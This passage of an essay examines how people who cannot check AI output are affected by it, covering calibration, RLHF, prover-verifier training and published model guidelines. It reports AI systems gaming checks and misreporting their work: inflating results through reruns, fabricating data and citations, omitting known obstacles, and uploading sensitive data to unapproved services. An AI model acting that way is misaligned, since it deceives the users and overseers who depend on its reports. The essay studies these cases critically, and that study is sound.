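The argument assumes that checking will continue to need a lot of human time. Catalini and colleagues reject having AI check AI instead, because the two may share blind spots and so create false confidence. They also suggest that people first adopted AI widely for tasks they could verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, but this is doubtful for chat. A reader can see in seconds that an answer is fluent, but participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted about half of the wrong answers they saw.

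Lean is the best reply to the argument because it is a proof checker that isn't an AI model and needs very little human time. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so people did it only for critical software such as cryptography. AI has made formal proofs much cheaper to write. In August 2026, Claude took 11 days to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned a five-year project to produce such a proof. Anthropic reports that Claude's proof has about 13 million lines, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passed two external checkers.

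Automation that makes results easier to produce can also make them easier to check, if the producer has to supply a proof that a simple program can check. Producers don't always supply one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once, and only about 42% of their main results had Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the others might have problems. Mathematicians who want to use the results without Lean versions have to check them by reading the proofs.

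Outside mathematics, producers can at least make their work easier to inspect. Ma (2026) agrees in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that checking has become the bottleneck. Ma thinks better AI alone won't fix this, because dishonest or careless people can always flood journals with plausible papers, and proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Scientists make the diagram once, and each later reader can check one link without reconstructing the whole argument.

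Ma has built only a prototype, and a design alone doesn't show that the approach works. A reader without domain expertise could see that a claim about a drug rests on a single trial with 20 patients, but might not know whether the trial used the right dose. The reply to Catalini and colleagues is therefore strong for mathematics and some software, but weaker where checking means judging evidence.

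### When there is no cheap check

Some outputs are hard for anyone to check. A company that asks an AI model where to build its only factory will see how that factory does, but not how it would have done elsewhere, so it can't verify the decision by waiting for the result. It can still check some of the facts behind the advice, such as land prices and local wages.

Long-range forecasts have a clear outcome, but it comes too late to help. If a model gives a 70% chance that a city will run short of water by 2050, the city has to decide about a reservoir long before then. Even in 2050, the outcome will reveal little, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. People can measure calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. About 80 independent forecasts at 70% are enough to estimate the true rate to within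 ten percentage points. A model can build this record on questions about next month, but doing well on those is uncertain evidence about its forecasts for the next 25 years.

With open-ended advice, people may not agree on what a correct answer would be. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to persuade her elderly father to stop driving. She can look up the law on older drivers, and she knows her father better than the chatbot does. But if he gives up his car and then becomes lonely, she and her brother may disagree about whether the advice was good.

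Developers can still score advice like this, for instance by asking users to rate it. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI agents may satisfy such measures without doing what people wanted. In Eigner and colleagues' terms, the rating records whether she liked the answer on the day she read it. She may not find out how her father copes without a car until months later.

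## How the machine's own conduct affects people who cannot check it

People who cannot check a machine's work depend on how the machine describes it. Suppose the treasurer of a small charity, who has no training in accounting, asks an AI agent to reconcile three years of accounts. The agent can't open the file for March, so it estimates that month's spending from the months around it. If the agent reports this, the treasurer can find the file and send it again without any accounting knowledge. If it doesn't, the finished table looks to her just like a correct one.

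A reader who cannot check an answer can judge it using the model's stated confidence, the gaps it admits, the sources it cites and its account of any steps that failed. But all of these come from the same system as the answer. In his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who think a confident wrong number is worse than honest uncertainty, because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

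Even a source the reader can follow may mislead. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent had to name large lakes and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. In another, a model couldn't find earnings figures for a California county, so it invented some and attributed them to a legitimate source.

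Someone who knows nothing about economics could expose the invented earnings figures by opening the source, if it is public. The lake citation would pass that test because the page contains the answer, so the reader would have to notice who had published it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can test a model's stated confidence for calibration, as they would a forecaster's. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with 90% confidence in 600 of its answers and 60% confidence in the other 400. It is perfectly calibrated if 540 answers in the first group and 240 in the second are right.

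Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

If only 450 of the 600 answers at 90% confidence were right, the gap in that group would be 15 percentage points. With no gap in the other group, the ECE would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

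Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a reader can find the wrong answers. The calibrated model above got 780 of its 1,000 answers right. If it had given 78% confidence for every answer, it would have been just as well calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have helped a reader tell which 220 were wrong.

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect discrimination scores 1. The model that gave 78% confidence every time scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the model that used two levels of confidence scores about 0.71. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), AI models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

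### What models know and what users think they know

Little of this information may reach the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and usually its explanations. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right without seeing the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible responses.

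In the first experiment, people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, but people who read the explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, which is worse than most users would expect. The choice of questions is less likely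 to explain why people were poor at spotting wrong answers, since the models' confidence was a good guide on the same questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

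The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

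A machine's honest statement of uncertainty doesn't give a non-expert a better answer, so it helps most if they can ask someone else or put off the decision. The same is true of the traffic-light warnings that Qazi and colleagues tested.

### Why training on approval can reward sounding right

Developers who train a model on people's ratings commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first learns to produce answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. This process can reward wrong answers if the raters can't tell that they are wrong.

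Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Raters then approve 70% of its answers. If the model learns to write wrong answers so persuasively that raters approve 70% of those, its overall approval rate rises to 80%. To reach 80% through accuracy alone, it would have to be right 75% of the time.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people when nobody is trying to make them deceptive. They trained small models to answer two-option questions about long passages, using one reward based on judgments of similar answers and another based on general chatbot ratings. They also trained a model to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training.

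| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before training | Judgments that were wrong, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. With the first kind of reward, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but had fewer of the errors people usually look for.

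These evaluators mainly lacked time, since they had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because the reward there did not come from human ratings. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people tested programs with a few easy inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which naturally teaches a model to pass simple tests. The experiment still shows that a shallow check becomes much less useful once developers train a model to pass it, and shallow checks are often the only ones a non-expert can make.

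OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) describes GPT-5 as substantially better than earlier models on hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The problem therefore need not grow with each new model, but it has not disappeared. Debate training in 2026 still taught some models to exploit their judge's weaknesses.

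### Training for answers that a weaker reader can check

Developers can also reward a model for making its answers easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems, repeating three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
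3. They trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

The verifier learned to detect the tricks in the sneaky prover's solutions from each round, so it became harder to fool as training went on. People who checked solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, although they played no part in the training. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's work, so the same method can produce a model that is better at misleading people.

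A model trained to be both right and easy to check also solves fewer problems than one trained only to be right, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much legibility helps the reader catch errors. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and its readers catch 10% of its errors, so they accept nine wrong answers in every hundred. A more legible model is right 85% of the time, but its readers catch 60% of its errors and accept only six.

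A model's clearer writing helps only readers who can follow it. Kirchner and colleagues tested people on mathematics that many adults could work through with enough time. Someone who can't follow a proof in quantum physics, no matter how clearly a model writes it, would do better with a more accurate model than with a clearer one.

### How models report on their own work

After a long task, an AI agent usually writes a summary, which may be all that the user reads. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a new method for training AI models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a method that people had recently published but the agents had never seen.

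OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not produce a useful improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments, which let them report a lucky result as progress. If a worthless method's score varies randomly around the old score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the old score on average.

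The agents' working notes showed that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both agents also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods were based on.

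Owen and Bye write that the reports were not directly untrue, and that they can't tell to what extent the agents were deliberately cheating. Either way, a manager who read only the summaries would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing. Epoch's researchers discovered the problem because they knew what to look for and checked every result. The agents were given a single research task and largely failed it, so the case doesn't show how often models misreport work that goes well.

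Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol real coding tasks from its employees. In about one in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Someone who gives the model ten such tasks a day would encounter this about every 40 days, and might not recognise it.

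OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The document describing the models' safety tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had already come across what they left out.

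Omissions like these are especially bad for non-experts, who will take a report that mentions no problems as a sign that there were none. OpenAI substantially reduced such omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the company or an employer can improve a model's reports without retraining the model or relying on the user to know what to ask.

### Advice that leaves out the doubts

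A model may also give a researcher caveats that it leaves out when a manager asks for advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Hiroshi Okumura (2026) gave four models six descriptions of companies that had adopted AI. In one, staff took 40% less time to write reports after the AI was introduced, but the company had improved its working procedures at the same time, so the AI may not have been the cause.

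Okumura gave the model each case with two different prompts. An academic prompt asked it to examine the data in terms of causal relationships, and a practical prompt asked for advice on a management decision. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific reason to doubt that AI had caused the change. In a separate run, he followed the practical prompt with one sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgment in terms of causal relationships.

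| Model | Cautious responses, academic prompt | Cautious responses, practical prompt | Cautious responses after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Almost all the cautious responses to practical prompts came from one case, in which the manager asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five cases, managers asked for things like a proposal or a way to explain the benefits, and only one of 200 responses was cautious.

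The academic prompt and the follow-up both asked about causes, which is what Okumura was scoring, so the contrast partly measures whether models do what people ask. The study also covered only six cases, and the model that scored the responses was one of the four he tested. Okumura checked 50 of its scores himself and agreed with 90% of them.

The models could explain the weakness in the evidence when asked, but mostly didn't mention it otherwise. Non-experts most need to hear about the weakness, and their main problem is that they have to ask. An economist would think to ask what else had changed at the company, and would get a good answer. A manager who has never heard of confounding, in which some other factor explains an apparent effect, would probably accept the proposal and present it to the board.

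### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, and should help users make their own decisions.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Spec in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. This suits a user who may know nothing about employment contracts but knows which hours they want to work. Under the Spec, models also should not adopt a viewpoint just because they think the user wants to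 hear it.

OpenAI's Model Spec also includes the principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. The new version makes this a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. An expert might reasonably switch off warnings they don't need, but a non-expert could switch off warnings without understanding what they were giving up.

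In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. It asks Claude to behave like a highly ethical professional, who works carefully even if nobody will check and is honest about what they did, how confident they are and any mistakes they made. It also asks Claude to express calibrated uncertainty and share relevant information by default, and prohibits it from creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements.

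Fable 5's report on its experiments largely did what that prohibition forbids, so the constitution did not prevent the behaviour. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can test a specific rule more easily, since they can see whether a model stated its assumptions. But a professional's general sense of honesty might cover omissions that no rule anticipated. Epoch's test gives little reason to prefer either approach, because models from both companies left out information that the reader needed.

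### The costs of candour

If a model attaches a warning to every answer, the warnings don't help users tell which answers are wrong. Selective warnings are more useful, though many will still be false alarms. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and it flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The user sees 125 warnings, of which only 30 (24%) are about real errors.

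Those warnings, like a non-expert's own doubts, are valuable if a specialist can look at the flagged answers. A user without a specialist would find that most flagged answers are fine, and might learn to ignore the warnings. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond to expressions of doubt, but each participant judged only 40 answers, so the experiment can't show whether people would still respond after months of false alarms.

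A model could instead withhold any answer it is unsure about, but it would then withhold many correct answers too. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require discarding over half of its valid answers. If the model originally answered 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and 250 incorrectly, users would avoid about 230 errors but lose more than 375 right answers, many of which they could not have worked out for themselves.

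Whether a model should withhold an uncertain answer depends on what the user would do with a wrong one. Someone who wants to know whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat is better off with no answer than with one that is 80% likely to be right, but someone naming a garden flower loses little if the answer is wrong. A single threshold for withholding answers would serve one of them badly. In most cases a model can give the answer along with its confidence and, if the stakes are unclear, ask what the user plans to do with it.

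Warnings are also more useful when they are specific. The charity's treasurer could not act on a general notice that AI can make mistakes, but she could check the March spending if the agent told her that it had been unable to open that month's file and had estimated the figure.
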